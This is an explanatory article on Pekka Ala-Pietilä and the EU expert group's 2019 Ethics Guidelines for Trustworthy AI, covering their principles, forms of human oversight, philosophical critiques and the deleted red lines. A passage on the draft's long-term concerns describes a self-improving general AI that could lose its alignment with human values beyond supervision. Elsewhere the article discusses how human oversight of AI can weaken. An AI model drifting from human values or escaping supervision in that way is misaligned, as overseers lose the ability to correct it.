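# Pekka Ala-Pietilä and the EU Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI

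## Pekka Ala-Pietilä, his views on AI, and the expert group he chaired

Pekka Ala-Pietilä (born 1957) is a Finnish businessman and a former president of Nokia. From 2018 to 2020 he chaired the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (the expert group), 52 people chosen by the European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, to advise it on AI. The group's best-known work is the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of 8 April 2019 (the Guidelines). The Guidelines are not legally binding, but they supplied much of the vocabulary the EU later used to debate AI, including in its AI Act of 2024, a regulation that bans some uses of AI and imposes duties on others. Some critics, including members of the group, thought that industry had softened the text.

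### From Nokia to Finland's AI programme

Ala-Pietilä studied economics and came to AI as a manager. According to Sitra, Finland's public innovation fund, he worked at Nokia from 1984 to 2005, as president of its mobile phone business from 1992 to 1998 and as president of the whole corporation from 1999. Jorma Ollila was Nokia's chief executive, though journalists sometimes give Ala-Pietilä that title too, as Computer Weekly did in *Finnish government backs national AI development strategy*. He then co-founded Blyk, a mobile operator funded by advertising, and ran it until 2011. Since then he has mostly chaired boards, including those of the packaging company Huhtamaki and, according to its profile *Pekka Ala-Pietilä*, the media and learning company Sanoma from 2016 and the digital-map company HERE Technologies from 2021. He also sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP throughout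 his time in Brussels.

Ala-Pietilä's first public job in AI was leading a Finnish working group. In May 2017 Mika Lintilä, Finland's economic affairs minister, asked the group how the country could become a frontrunner in applying AI. Its first report, *Finland's Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment published in 2017, is a growth plan. The report compares AI to a turbocharger in the engine of information technology and to Popeye's spinach. It relies on a ranking of 11 developed countries that put Finland second for the economic growth AI could bring.

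The group then proposed eight "key actions". It wanted companies to get incentives to adopt AI, data to flow between all sectors, and citizens to be able to use their own data under a scheme called MyData. It proposed an "accelerator" and special trial zones, called "areas of free intelligence", to speed up progress. It also wanted a centre of excellence and a master's degree in AI, bolder research funding, a digital assistant called Aurora to guide citizens through public services, and new partnerships between the state and companies. The eighth action was for Finland to sit "in the driver's seat" in drawing up a European agenda for AI.

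The group put off some follow-up questions, including ethics. The Finnish programme took up ethics later in *Work in the age of artificial intelligence* (2018), which Koski and Husso edited. A separate working group under Osmo Soininvaara wrote that report, so it is weak evidence of Ala-Pietilä's own views.

In Brussels the order was reversed and ethics came first, but some of the Finnish ideas reappeared. The trial zones resemble the "sandboxes" for testing AI that Commission officials discussed at the expert group's first meeting, though regulators elsewhere already used that word, so the resemblance proves little. The link is clearer for "network of networks", a phrase Ala-Pietilä and his deputy Ilona Lundström used in their 2017 preface to describe the circle of experts behind the report. In Brussels he told the expert group to draw on its members' existing networks, and in 2021 the phrase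 became the heading of a proposal he co-wrote on global AI governance.

### What the Commission wanted from the group

The Commission published its AI strategy on 25 April 2018. Two months later, Khalil Rouhana, deputy head of the Commission's digital department, explained its three pillars to the new expert group, according to the European Commission's *The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018). They were building up Europe's technology and its industry's use of AI, preparing for the social and economic changes that would follow, and establishing "an appropriate ethical and legal framework". Rouhana complained that Europe lagged behind the US and Asia in investment, and named a goal of €20 billion a year beyond 2020. The group's work therefore involved industrial policy as well as ethics from the start.

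The members came from universities, business and civil society. The Commission chose them from nearly 500 applicants, according to its *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). The number of members from industry later drew complaints. Lucilla Sioli, the Commission's director for AI, said that Working Group 1 would write the ethics guidelines and Working Group 2 a policy and investment strategy, each with its own chair. She wanted practical guidelines, with advice on how to achieve goals such as "transparency" in a real system. Members immediately worried that the two groups' work would diverge, and the Commission agreed that the results had to be collective work.

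The group produced these documents:

- 18 December 2018: the draft of the Guidelines, for public consultation, and a separate paper defining AI.
- 8 April 2019: the Guidelines.
- 26 June 2019: *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, with 33 recommendations.
- 17 July 2020: the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a questionnaire with which organisations check their own systems.
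- July 2020: *Sectoral Considerations*, on how to apply the recommendations in the public sector, in healthcare, and in manufacturing and the internet of things.

The European Commission says that, after the Assembly of the European AI Alliance in June 2019, it gave the group one more year, partly so that organisations could try out the Guidelines. The group produced its 2020 documents during this extension.

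### The meeting of 27 June 2018

Rouhana opened the first meeting, announced partway through that Ala-Pietilä would be chair, and handed the rest of the day over to him. The minutes record no vote and give no reasons for the choice. For the two working groups, by contrast, Rouhana asked for volunteers. A plausible guess is that Ala-Pietilä's work on the Finnish programme counted in his favour, since he had just led a mixed group of officials, companies and academics to a published plan.

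Forty-four of the 52 members attended. The minutes do not name the speakers in the discussion. One participant wanted the strategy to concentrate on European competitiveness, and the Commission agreed, remarking that "AI cannot be imposed on us". Another wanted a legal framework to protect consumers, developed in parallel with the ethical one and written into the group's mandate. The Commission agreed at least that putting the framework into practice would have to cover legal protections.

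Ala-Pietilä then chaired two rounds of small-group work. In the first, on ethics, members strongly agreed that AI must not override the fundamental rights that European law already guarantees. They agreed just as strongly that the guidelines should not repeat those rights or the EU's data protection law, and should keep to what is special about AI. Members wanted the framework to support innovation and growth and to avoid both too much regulation and too little. One suggestion was to hold academics and industry to different criteria so that the rules would not over-restrict advanced research. The rapporteur also noted a strongly felt "need to retain human control over AI". Members raised concerns about military systems too, and wanted limits on what people should do with AI, as opposed to what they can do.

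The second round, on policy, raised very different concerns. Members worried that Europe was "bleeding" talent and that 27 or 28 national rulebooks would break up the market. They suggested a single research centre, a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva. They also asked for "a reactive approach to regulation and compliance", which could mean that regulators should respond quickly or that rules should come only after something has gone wrong. The second reading is hard to reconcile with the oversight processes they had requested in the ethics round.

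The minutes record almost none of Ala-Pietilä's own opinions. He went through the deadlines, urged the members to move fast and asked them to exceed their own expectations, as a chair typically does. Disagreements persisted under him. Köszegi, a professor of labour science in Vienna and a member of the group, later described its discussions as "intense, difficult and at times emotional".

### The European AI Alliance

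People outside the group could comment through the European AI Alliance, an online forum that the Commission opened on 14 June 2018, the day it announced the group's members. Anyone could join, and the expert group acted as the Alliance's steering group. A thousand people had signed up by the first meeting, and membership later passed 4,000.

For the group's first workshop, on 20 September 2018, the Commission asked the Alliance for input on five topics, including "trusted AI" and transparency. Sioli reported in *First workshop of the High-Level Expert Group on AI* that the Commission received 40 replies and passed them all to the experts in one file. That was few for a forum of that size, but Sioli found useful ideas in them, such as a European chain of certification for AI. The Commission also credits Alliance members with detailed feedback on the Guidelines.

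The forum also met in person. Five hundred members attended the first Assembly in Brussels on 26 June 2019, where the expert group presented its policy recommendations and invited organisations to test its assessment list. The civil-liberties organisation Homo Digitalis, a member since June 2018, attended and welcomed both. More than 1,900 people joined the second Assembly online in October 2020. By then the expert group no longer existed, and discussion had turned to the law that the Commission was preparing. The Alliance continued for several years after the group ended, until the Commission replaced it with a successor focused on getting AI into use, which data.europa.eu describes in *The Apply AI Alliance*.

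### What the group meant by AI, and by "human-centric"

At the first meeting, the Commission warned the members not to spend all their time on the question "What is AI?". Its own rough answer was that AI brings autonomy into artefacts. Members wanted a definition that did not depend on any one technique, and Ala-Pietilä asked for suggestions on a sub-group to look at the scope of AI, provided that it worked efficiently. The result was the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *A Definition of AI* (2018).

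Under the definition, humans design an AI system and give it a complex goal. The system perceives its surroundings, interprets the data it collects, reasons about the results, and decides which action will best reach the goal. It then acts, either physically, as a robot does, or digitally, as a program does when it rejects a loan application. Some systems also learn by analysing how their earlier actions changed their surroundings, but learning is optional, so a program that follows rules written by hand can count as AI. As a science, AI includes machine learning, machine reasoning (such as planning and search) and robotics. The European Commission's *A definition of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) says the definition is meant to create a shared understanding that non-experts can also use in debates on ethics and policy.

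The goal in this definition comes from people, which leads to the second notion, human-centric AI. This is AI that people treat as a means to human well-being and freedom and never as an end in itself. Fredrik Heintz, a computer scientist at Linköping University and a member of the group, wrote in a commentary for Larsson's *Human-Centred AI in the EU* (2020) that Europe wants AI, but not just any AI, and that AI is there to improve people's lives. On this view, somebody has to show whom a system helps, and how, before a faster rollout counts as progress. A faster rollout would always count as progress if AI were worth having for its own sake or simply because a rival has it.

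The notion does not settle which humans AI should benefit. Software that monitors staff, for example, may benefit an employer at the staff's expense. Rouhana's slogan at the first meeting, that AI is not for the elite but for everyone, points to this problem but offers no way to resolve it.

### Ala-Pietilä's own views

Ala-Pietilä's own views on AI are less well documented than his role would suggest, and much of what is recorded reflects views he shared with the groups he led. As head of the Finnish programme, he spoke for others. In *Finland is making the most of artificial intelligence*, he told Finland.fi that the government was "acutely aware that AI will change our jobs and careers". At the 2019 Assembly, he presented the main points of the expert group's policy recommendations, including a single European market for trustworthy AI and a risk-based approach to governance. Aphaia's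 *First European AI Alliance Assembly overview* lists these points.

The fullest statement of Ala-Pietilä's views on AI under his own name is a book chapter, *A Framework for Global Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence and its Governance* (Ala-Pietilä and Smuha, 2021). His co-author, Nathalie Smuha, is a legal scholar at KU Leuven who had coordinated the expert group for the Commission. The phrase "human-centric" appears in the chapter only in the title of a Commission document, but the idea is there. AI, they write, "is not a force of nature, but a tool designed by human beings", so humans are entirely responsible for whether and how it is used. They also acknowledge a gap in this idea, because people who praise the benefits of AI do not always specify who gets them, and a gain for one group can harm another.

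Ala-Pietilä and Smuha compare trust in AI to trust in banks and air travel. People hand over their savings or board a plane without knowing whether the particular clerk or airline is honest, because they rely on safeguards such as inspections, certified pilots and compensation when something goes wrong. Ala-Pietilä and Smuha argue that AI systems need the same kind of safeguards, as do the data and digital infrastructure beneath them. Without these, they argue, citizens and companies will hold back from using AI and will not get its benefits.

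That last step is weaker than the rest. They offer no evidence that distrust keeps people from using AI, and people use plenty of technology that they distrust. The comparison with banks and planes is still interesting, because the safeguards around both are largely compulsory. Ala-Pietilä and his co-author accept this, and want binding rules where the risk is high and voluntary standards or certification for some other matters. They add that many existing requirements for AI are non-binding and still too vague to hold anyone accountable, a frank statement from Ala-Pietilä, who had chaired the group that wrote one such set.

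DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association with a seat in the group, used the slogan "responsible competitiveness" in *High-Level Expert Group unveils new tool for responsible AI* (2020). Ala-Pietilä and Smuha do not use the phrase in their chapter, but they defend a similar idea. They argue that states that treat AI as a race with fixed winners and losers will turn to protectionism and neglect the harm they do to others, and that everyone will eventually lose. Common rules, in their view, would let companies compete hard without competing on safety. Ala-Pietilä, a businessman, supports regulation because he wants a level playing field and expects it to lead to more innovation.

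Ala-Pietilä and Smuha take a cautious approach to international cooperation. They would rather use existing bodies than found new ones, and have those bodies sit in on each other's meetings, as the Council of Europe and the OECD did in the expert group. They want countries that agree to go ahead and let others join later. They admit that this works much better between countries that compete for markets than between countries with different political values, where an agreement lasts only as long as the interests behind it. But they also thought governments were discussing matters such as military AI and cyberattacks too slowly for the danger involved, and in a footnote they ask for a common global stance on attempts to build artificial general intelligence, however likely those attempts are to succeed.

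They think agreement on requirements matters "significantly more" than agreement on a definition of AI, because a basic algorithm can do harm whether or not it counts as AI. They consider agreement on how to check those requirements at least as important. Two countries may require different levels of accuracy from the same system, but neither can tell whether it passes unless both measure accuracy in the same way. They also consider the choice between the expert group's own term, "Trustworthy AI", and "Responsible AI" less important than what a system and the people behind it must do to earn the name.

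## What the Guidelines mean by trustworthy AI

The expert group gave trustworthy AI three components, which must hold throughout a system's life cycle. The AI must be lawful, complying with all applicable laws and regulations. It must be ethical, respecting ethical principles and values even where no law requires it. And it must be robust, both technically and in its social setting, because a system can do harm even when everyone involved means well. Each component is necessary but not sufficient on its own. For instance, a recruitment program could comply with every law and have well-meaning developers, and still reject good candidates because it misreads foreign diplomas.

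### Why the Guidelines leave out the law

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) had only two components, "ethical purpose" and technical robustness. Ethical purpose covered fundamental rights, existing regulation, and principles and values. The consultation drew more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). In the final text, the expert group made lawfulness a separate component and widened robustness to include the social setting. Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, describes the final framework as more streamlined, with more on existing law and on conflicts between principles.

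The expert group treated lawfulness as a separate part of trustworthy AI, but its Guidelines give guidance only on ethical and robust AI. The group assumed that readers already obey the law, and it disclaimed any legal advice. This fits the members' early wish not to repeat existing law, and the group planned to discuss new regulation in its later policy recommendations. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) made a case for looking beyond the law in *AI4People*, a set of proposals for a "Good AI Society". They argued that legal compliance is necessary but far from enough, and compared this to the difference between playing by the rules and playing well.

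Because the Guidelines don't cover lawfulness, a company can work through the whole document and still not know whether its system is legal. Since lawfulness is a necessary condition, the company can't know whether the system is trustworthy either. The Guidelines present privacy and non-discrimination as ethical requirements, although EU law already makes much of both compulsory, so a hurried reader could mistake a legal duty for a recommendation. The comparison with playing well also works only if the rules of the game are adequate. The expert group correctly pointed out in the draft that there was no legal vacuum around AI, but the Guidelines don't say whether the existing laws were good enough for it.

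### From rights to principles to requirements

The ethical part of the Guidelines runs from the abstract to the concrete. It starts from the EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights. The expert group picked out five families of rights that matter most for AI: human dignity; individual freedom; democracy, justice and the rule of law; equality, non-discrimination and solidarity; and citizens' rights, such as access to public documents. It then linked these rights to four principles:

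- **Respect for human autonomy:** people who deal with AI keep control over their own lives, and AI systems do not unjustifiably coerce, deceive or manipulate them.
- **Prevention of harm:** AI systems neither cause harm nor make it worse, and developers pay special attention to vulnerable people and to imbalances of power.
- **Fairness:** people share the benefits and costs of AI justly, without unfair bias, and can contest decisions and seek redress.
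- **Explicability:** people can find out what a system can do and what it is for, and, as far as possible, why it produced a particular result.

From the principles come seven requirements, and an assessment list turns those into questions.

Human oversight shows how the steps connect. Article 1 of the Charter protects human dignity and Article 6 protects liberty. If every person has a worth that nobody may diminish, people should be free to make choices about their own lives, which is the principle of respect for autonomy. A machine should therefore not make those choices with nobody able to step in, which is the requirement of human oversight. In the draft, the expert group used another example, which went from dignity through autonomy to informed consent, because people can only choose freely whether to use an AI system if they know enough about it.

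Human oversight of an AI system does not always protect the autonomy of the people the system affects. Suppose a bank employee can overturn a program's decision to refuse a loan. A human is then in charge, but the applicant has no more control than before. The oversight protects the applicant's autonomy only if the employee uses it on the applicant's behalf. The Guidelines partly address this problem by pairing oversight with "human agency", which includes people's right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with serious effects on them.

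The expert group knew the scheme was looser than it looked, and admitted in the draft that values may often come before rights and principles. It also called rights the "bedrock" of ethical principles, having called ethics the "foundation" of rights a page earlier. This is circular, but the circularity matters little if the scheme is a way of organising considerations that support one another.

### The debt to medical ethics

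The expert group largely took the principles from AI4People, which is another reason not to read the derivation too literally. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher then at Oxford, chaired AI4People, and he and at least three of his co-authors (Raja Chatila, Virginia Dignum and Francesca Rossi) were also members of the expert group.

Floridi and colleagues collected 47 principles from six documents, including the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 and the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI. They compared these with four principles common in medical ethics: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy and justice. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress had set out those four in their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. The AI principles fitted the four surprisingly well, but none of the four specifically required that people be able to understand how a system works and know who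 is responsible for it. Floridi and colleagues added "explicability" to cover both.

The expert group adopted all five in the draft. In the final text it dropped beneficence as a separate principle and renamed non-maleficence "prevention of harm" and justice "fairness". Dropping beneficence was a substantive change because, as Floridi and colleagues had argued, doing good and avoiding harm are distinct principles, even if they sound equivalent. A useless but harmless app, for example, satisfies the duty to avoid harm but benefits nobody.

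One plausible reason for the change is that beneficence suits doctors better than software companies. A doctor has a duty to act for a patient's good, but a company has no comparable duty to everyone its product affects. Still, the omission is awkward for a document about human-centric AI. The Guidelines restore some of the lost content in a requirement on societal and environmental well-being, which they base on fairness and prevention of harm.

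### The seven requirements

The expert group's draft listed ten requirements, which the group reduced to seven in the final Guidelines, mainly by merging them. Of the seven, only the requirement on well-being had no counterpart in the draft's list, although the draft mentioned sustainability and the environment when discussing its principles.

| Requirement | What it asks | Counterpart in the draft |
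|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed decisions about AI systems, and humans supervise those systems. | Respect for human autonomy; governance of AI autonomy |
| Technical robustness and safety | The system resists attacks, gives accurate and reproducible results, and has a fallback plan, such as asking a human operator before it continues. | Robustness; safety |
| Privacy and data governance | Organisations protect personal data, check the quality of their data and control who has access to it. | Respect for privacy; data governance |
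| Transparency | Organisations keep decisions traceable, explain them in terms that suit the audience, and tell people when they are dealing with AI. | Transparency |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Developers avoid unfair bias, make systems accessible to people with disabilities, and involve those whom a system affects. | Non-discrimination; design for all |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Developers consider the effects on society, future generations, other living beings and the environment. | None |
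| Accountability | Somebody answers for the system and its results, auditors can examine it, and people can get redress. | Accountability |

Developers should build the requirements into their systems, and organisations that deploy AI should make sure that what they use and sell meets them. Users and the wider public should know about the requirements and be able to insist on them. The expert group considered all seven equally important but knew that they can interfere with one another. It warned in the draft that transparency can make misuse easier and that correcting bias can conflict with protecting privacy.

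### Three forms of human oversight

The Guidelines distinguish three ways for humans to oversee an AI system, which the bank's loan program can illustrate:

- **Human-in-the-loop:** a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. An employee could approve or change each loan decision.
- **Human-on-the-loop:** people can intervene while they design the system, and they monitor it in operation. The bank would set limits for the program and then watch its pattern of refusals.
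- **Human-in-command:** people oversee the system's overall activity, including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide when and how to use it. The bank could decide not to use the program at all, or let its employees override it.

The expert group acknowledged that a human in the loop is in many cases neither possible nor desirable. Nobody can review every message that a spam filter blocks, and an emergency braking system that waited for permission would brake too late. The group therefore said that, other things being equal, the less oversight a human can exercise over a system, the more extensive testing and the stricter governance it needs.

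In the draft, the need for testing and governance grew with the degree of autonomy that people give a system. In the final wording, it depends on what the human can actually do. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that overseers keep their competence only through practice, and that handing more work to a capable system takes that practice away. If so, oversight can weaken while the system stays the same, and the final rule would then require more testing while the draft's would not. The piece is more argument than measurement, but the worry is not new. Floridi and colleagues had already warned that loss of skill in medical diagnosis or aviation could be dangerous if an AI system malfunctioned or came under attack.

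Checking whether oversight works is harder than requiring it. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), traditional compliance tests are hard to apply to the AI Act's requirement for effective oversight, which includes keeping overseers aware of their own tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The Guidelines' sliding scale, which calls for more testing when people exercise less oversight, is hard to apply for the same reason. It depends on knowing how much oversight a person really exercises and how much testing would make up for the rest, and the Guidelines give no formula for either.

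### The hard case of predictive policing

The expert group used predictive policing to show how its principles can conflict. Police forces use AI to predict where crimes will happen or who might commit them. This could reduce crime, which would serve the principle of prevention of harm. But it can also involve surveillance that intrudes on people's liberty and privacy, which conflicts with the principle of respect for autonomy.

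The Guidelines do not rank the principles or give a fixed solution for such conflicts. They call for accountable public deliberation and for reasoning from evidence instead of intuition. They also say that a system's overall benefits should substantially exceed the foreseeable risks to individuals. The expert group said that practitioners cannot be expected to find the right answer from the principles alone. The draft had only advised going back to the underlying rights and having an ethics expert at hand.

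Applied to predictive policing, this advice shifts attention to whether the software reduces crime at all, which was still unclear when the Guidelines came out. If it doesn't, there is no benefit to weigh against the surveillance. The expert group also described the conflict between its principles too simply. Wrongful suspicion is itself a harm, so the principle of prevention of harm counts both for and against the software. The principle of fairness matters as well, because a program that learns from past arrests can send officers back to the neighbourhoods they already patrol most.

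If the software does work, however, whoever runs the deliberation makes the decision, and the framework doesn't specify who that should be. *Ethical guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence and value conflict challenges* (Petersen, 2021) discusses the same problem in criminal sentencing, where values such as accuracy, privacy, non-discrimination and transparency can clash.

The Guidelines set one limit on this weighing. They treat some fundamental rights, such as human dignity, and the principles that correspond to them as absolute, so no benefit can justify violating them. This is compatible with leaving the principles unranked, since a prohibition can rule out some options without deciding among the rest. But it is hard to reconcile with how the Guidelines derive the principles from fundamental rights. Respect for autonomy corresponds to dignity, so it should be absolute too, yet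 the Guidelines offer predictive policing as an example of how autonomy can conflict with preventing harm.

The best fix is probably to split the principle of autonomy, which rests on both dignity and liberty. The law may restrict liberty for good reasons, so the part that rests on liberty can be weighed against other considerations, while the part that rests on dignity cannot. The argument over predictive policing then depends on which right is at stake. A critic will say that treating a person as a risk score violates dignity, the police will say that it only affects privacy, and the Guidelines give neither side a way to prove its point.

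### Can AI be trustworthy at all?

Some philosophers object to the term "trustworthy AI". Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the expert group, called the idea "conceptual nonsense" in *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, a 2019 article that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished in part. He wrote that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy, and that an untrustworthy company or government with good, robust AI would just behave unethically more effectively. His wider complaint was about the politics of the Guidelines.

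The fullest version of the conceptual argument comes from Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, which criticises the expert group directly. The argument has four steps:

1. To trust someone is more than to predict what they will do. It presupposes that they act out of goodwill or that they are responsible for what they ought to do.
2. AI systems have no goodwill and cannot bear responsibility.
3. So people can rely on AI systems but cannot really trust them.
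4. Only something that people can trust can be worthy of trust, so AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

The argument depends mostly on its first step. Ryan distinguishes three accounts of trust. On the rational account, trust is a calculation about what someone will do, and motives don't matter. On the affective account, I trust a friend with a secret because I expect the friend to care that I am counting on them. On the normative account, I expect the friend to keep the secret because they ought to. All three accounts involve confidence, a belief in the other's competence, and vulnerability to what they do. AI can meet these conditions, as a self-driving car does for its passenger. But Ryan argues that only a being with motives or responsibilities can betray anyone, and that the rational account, which leaves betrayal out, describes reliance rather than trust.

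He also sees a practical danger that people who say they trust the machine may forget the company that built it. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (2022) contains a similar warning about placing responsibility on things that cannot bear it.

One reply is that the Guidelines are not only about machines. The expert group acknowledged that people do not usually ascribe trust to machines, and extended the idea to all the people and processes in a system's life cycle. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* describes a simpler approach, which treats "trusting AI" as a metaphor for trusting those who design or use it, since they are accountable. This is close to Ala-Pietilä and Smuha's comparison with banks and airlines.

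The reply works only in part. Ryan accepts trust in designers and organisations, but objects that the expert group put the technology itself on the same list, which it did. The Guidelines' glossary strengthens his objection because it borrows a definition of trust that includes beliefs about benevolence, a quality that is hard to attribute to software.

Other philosophers reject the first step. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, which does not require goodwill. As *Beyond the algorithm* explains, an AI system gets its obligations from its functions, both those its designers intended and those that come from a history of successful performance. A program for detecting tumours ought to detect tumours, and it is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to do so.

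In *Trustworthy AI*, their replies to critics, Simion and Kelp add an argument from ordinary language. People say that they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust their neighbour's old wreck. Anyone who thinks that only beings capable of betrayal can be trusted has to explain why so many people are wrong. The argument is fair but limited, because Ryan can answer that people use the word loosely, as they do when they say that a car "refuses" to start. It does show that "nonsense" is too strong, because people understand each other when they talk like this.

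Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, instead defines trustworthiness in terms of commitments. He follows the philosopher Katherine Hawley, who argues that trusting someone to do something means believing they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. On this view, an AI system is trustworthy if it upholds a documented set of commitments tied to its intended function, such as accuracy, fairness and explainability.

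Ferrario's example is a hospital program that sorts emergency patients by priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the developer retrains the program every night and adds new fairness constraints. Accuracy stays stable and the developer insists that nothing important has changed, but the program's explanations become useless to doctors, and some of them stop trusting it. In Ferrario's account, the program may no longer meet the commitments under which the hospital adopted it, an explanation that doesn't require the program to have motives. The seven requirements are probably most useful when read as a list of what such commitments should cover. This reading also takes account of the people who have to make the commitments and write them down.

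*The epistemologies of trust* (2026) reports that there is still no widespread agreement on what "trustworthy AI" means, and attributes this to conflicting worldviews. Metzinger's example of the untrustworthy government is a bigger problem for the Guidelines than the disputed term. A program that picks dissidents out of a crowd may fulfil its function perfectly, so it would count as trustworthy on an account based on function alone. The Guidelines improve on such an account because their principles rule out unjustified coercion and unfair discrimination. But they let the people who build and use the system judge what is unjustified or unfair, and in this case that means the government itself.

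## Red lines, long-term risks and the charge of ethics washing

A government that judges its own use of AI will rarely find it unjustified. One remedy is to set red lines, which are uses of AI that nobody may pursue whatever their benefits. The expert group considered setting some and asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to draw them up. According to Klöver and Fanta's report *No red lines*, which the research organisation AlgorithmWatch published in English, the two held several workshops and produced a list. It included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring as in China, automated facial recognition of individuals, and AI systems that pass for human.

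The group never published these red lines as prohibitions. Its December 2018 draft listed the same uses as examples of "critical concerns", as *The Rules Governing AI Are Being Shaped by Tech Firms* (2021) describes. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019) gives the impression that the group cut its red lines from the final version, but they had been removed before the consultation began. The deletion therefore can't be traced by comparing the two published texts, and the evidence for it comes from members of the group.

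### What changed between the draft and the final text

The draft and the final text cover the same five concerns:

| Concern | Draft (December 2018) | Final text (April 2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Identification without consent | Unless existing law or core values clearly warrant automatic identification, developers should assume that people have not consented. | Existing law must clearly warrant it. Where consent is the legal basis, it must be meaningful and verified. |
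| Covert AI | People must always know whether they are dealing with a human or a machine. Otherwise, those who control AI could manipulate them on an unprecedented scale. | The duty remains, but the warning about manipulation is gone. |
| Citizen scoring | Large-scale scoring of people's moral character by public authorities endangers freedom and autonomy. | The warning also covers private actors. Any scoring needs a clear justification, and people who cannot opt out must be able to challenge their scores. |
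| Lethal autonomous weapons | The group supports the European Parliament's call for a binding common position, but notes that such weapons could reduce collateral damage. | The support remains, and the remark about collateral damage is gone. |
| Longer-term concerns | The group names three possible technologies and explains the danger of each. | One paragraph calls for regular assessments, and a footnote lists the technologies. |

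So the final text is tougher than the draft in some places, notably on scoring. But the group cut one sentence that had worked as a red line. In a passage on citizens' rights, the draft had said that governments should never subject citizens to systematic scoring.

Whether a practice is listed as a concern or prohibited makes a practical difference. Suppose a city wants to rate its residents' behaviour and give the best-behaved priority for public housing. A red line would prohibit this, whereas the final text requires the city to show that its scheme is justified, proportionate and fair. A determined city can usually produce a document arguing that it is.

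The concerns also moved from the end of the chapter on ethical purpose in the draft to after the assessment list in the final text, where they follow examples of what AI could do for the climate, health and education. Developers who work through the principles, requirements and questions in order could finish before reaching the concerns.

The Guidelines treat human dignity as absolute, so Metzinger went too far when he told Klöver and Fanta that the document no longer contained any non-negotiable ethical principles. But an absolute right has little practical effect until someone names a use of AI that violates it, as the red lines would have done.

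### Disagreement and consultation

The High-Level Expert Group on AI opened its section on critical concerns by stating that its members had not agreed on how far the listed areas raised concerns, and it asked the public for specific input. It also reported disagreement over the longer-term concerns, which it called "highly controversial".

The consultation closed on 1 February 2019, and reactions to the draft differed widely. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about the risks of advanced AI, commented on it in January and was later disappointed that the final text was not stronger. Microsoft, by contrast, appeared pleased that the group had replaced red lines with concerns, according to *The Rules Governing AI Are Being Shaped by Tech Firms*. The company had no seat in the group, but it belonged to DIGITALEUROPE, which did. After the consultation, the group tightened some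 of its wording but added no prohibitions.

### The dispute over long-term risk

In the draft, the group started from the premise that all current AI was specific to one domain and needed well-trained scientists and engineers to specify its targets precisely. It then looked further ahead. Some future systems might be very unlikely, the group argued, but they could do very great harm, so it was worth investing in reducing the uncertainty about them. It gave three examples and explained each in a footnote:

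- **Artificial consciousness:** AI systems that have subjective experiences. They could suffer, possibly in large numbers, and people might have to grant them rights. The group noted that laboratories in France, the US and Japan were already trying to build such systems.
- **Artificial moral agents:** systems that reach their own moral judgments and act on them. They could make it hard to keep responsibility in human hands, and could threaten people's self-determination.
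- **Recursively self-improving artificial general intelligence:** a general AI that can develop a more powerful successor without supervision, which can then do the same.

The last footnote contains an early official statement of what researchers call the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system's goals match human values. The group warned that a self-improving system might lose its alignment even if its designers had carefully built human values into it. The designers can test only the system they made. Other systems make its successors, and a small change in goals at one stage could carry over to all the later ones.

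The group's remarks about probability don't fit together well. It said these scenarios might be very unlikely, but it also mentioned "black swans", events so rare that nobody can calculate their probability. Its conclusion doesn't depend on the low estimate, because there is reason to fund research when the harm could be enormous and nobody can calculate the odds.

Most of this is missing from the final text, including the footnotes on suffering, moral agents and the loss of alignment. One paragraph remains, in which the Guidelines call for regular assessments because the possible impact is high and the course of development uncertain. A single footnote lists general AI, artificial consciousness, moral agents, superintelligence and "transformative AI" as examples of what some people see as long-term concerns and many others find unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta therefore overstated the change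 when they reported that the section had disappeared completely.

That request is arguably more practical than anything in the draft, but the group did not say who should carry out the assessments or how often. The footnote is weaker still, since the number of people who find an idea unrealistic is no argument against it. The premise that AI is domain-specific is now outdated, because a single general-purpose model can write software, translate and prove mathematical theorems, and anyone can give it a task in plain language.

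Industry may not have been behind these cuts. Klöver and Fanta name two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, who reportedly threatened to withdraw from the group if the long-term concerns stayed in. Floridi had his own reasons to object, as he had already argued in public that superintelligent machines were implausible.

The other side had supporters in the group too. One member was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has helped to found and fund organisations that study threats to human survival. Towards the end of the drafting, Metzinger also worked on text for the Guidelines with Häggström, who was not a member. Häggström (2019) wrote in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that none of their joint work appeared in the final version, but did not describe what they had proposed.

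### Metzinger's account

Metzinger criticised the Guidelines in an op-ed for the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* as soon as they came out. In extracts republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". He accused the group of ignoring long-term risks, glossing over hard problems such as explainability, and pretending to know things that nobody really knows. He saw the talk of trustworthy AI as a way to develop future markets, with ethics as decoration for an investment strategy.

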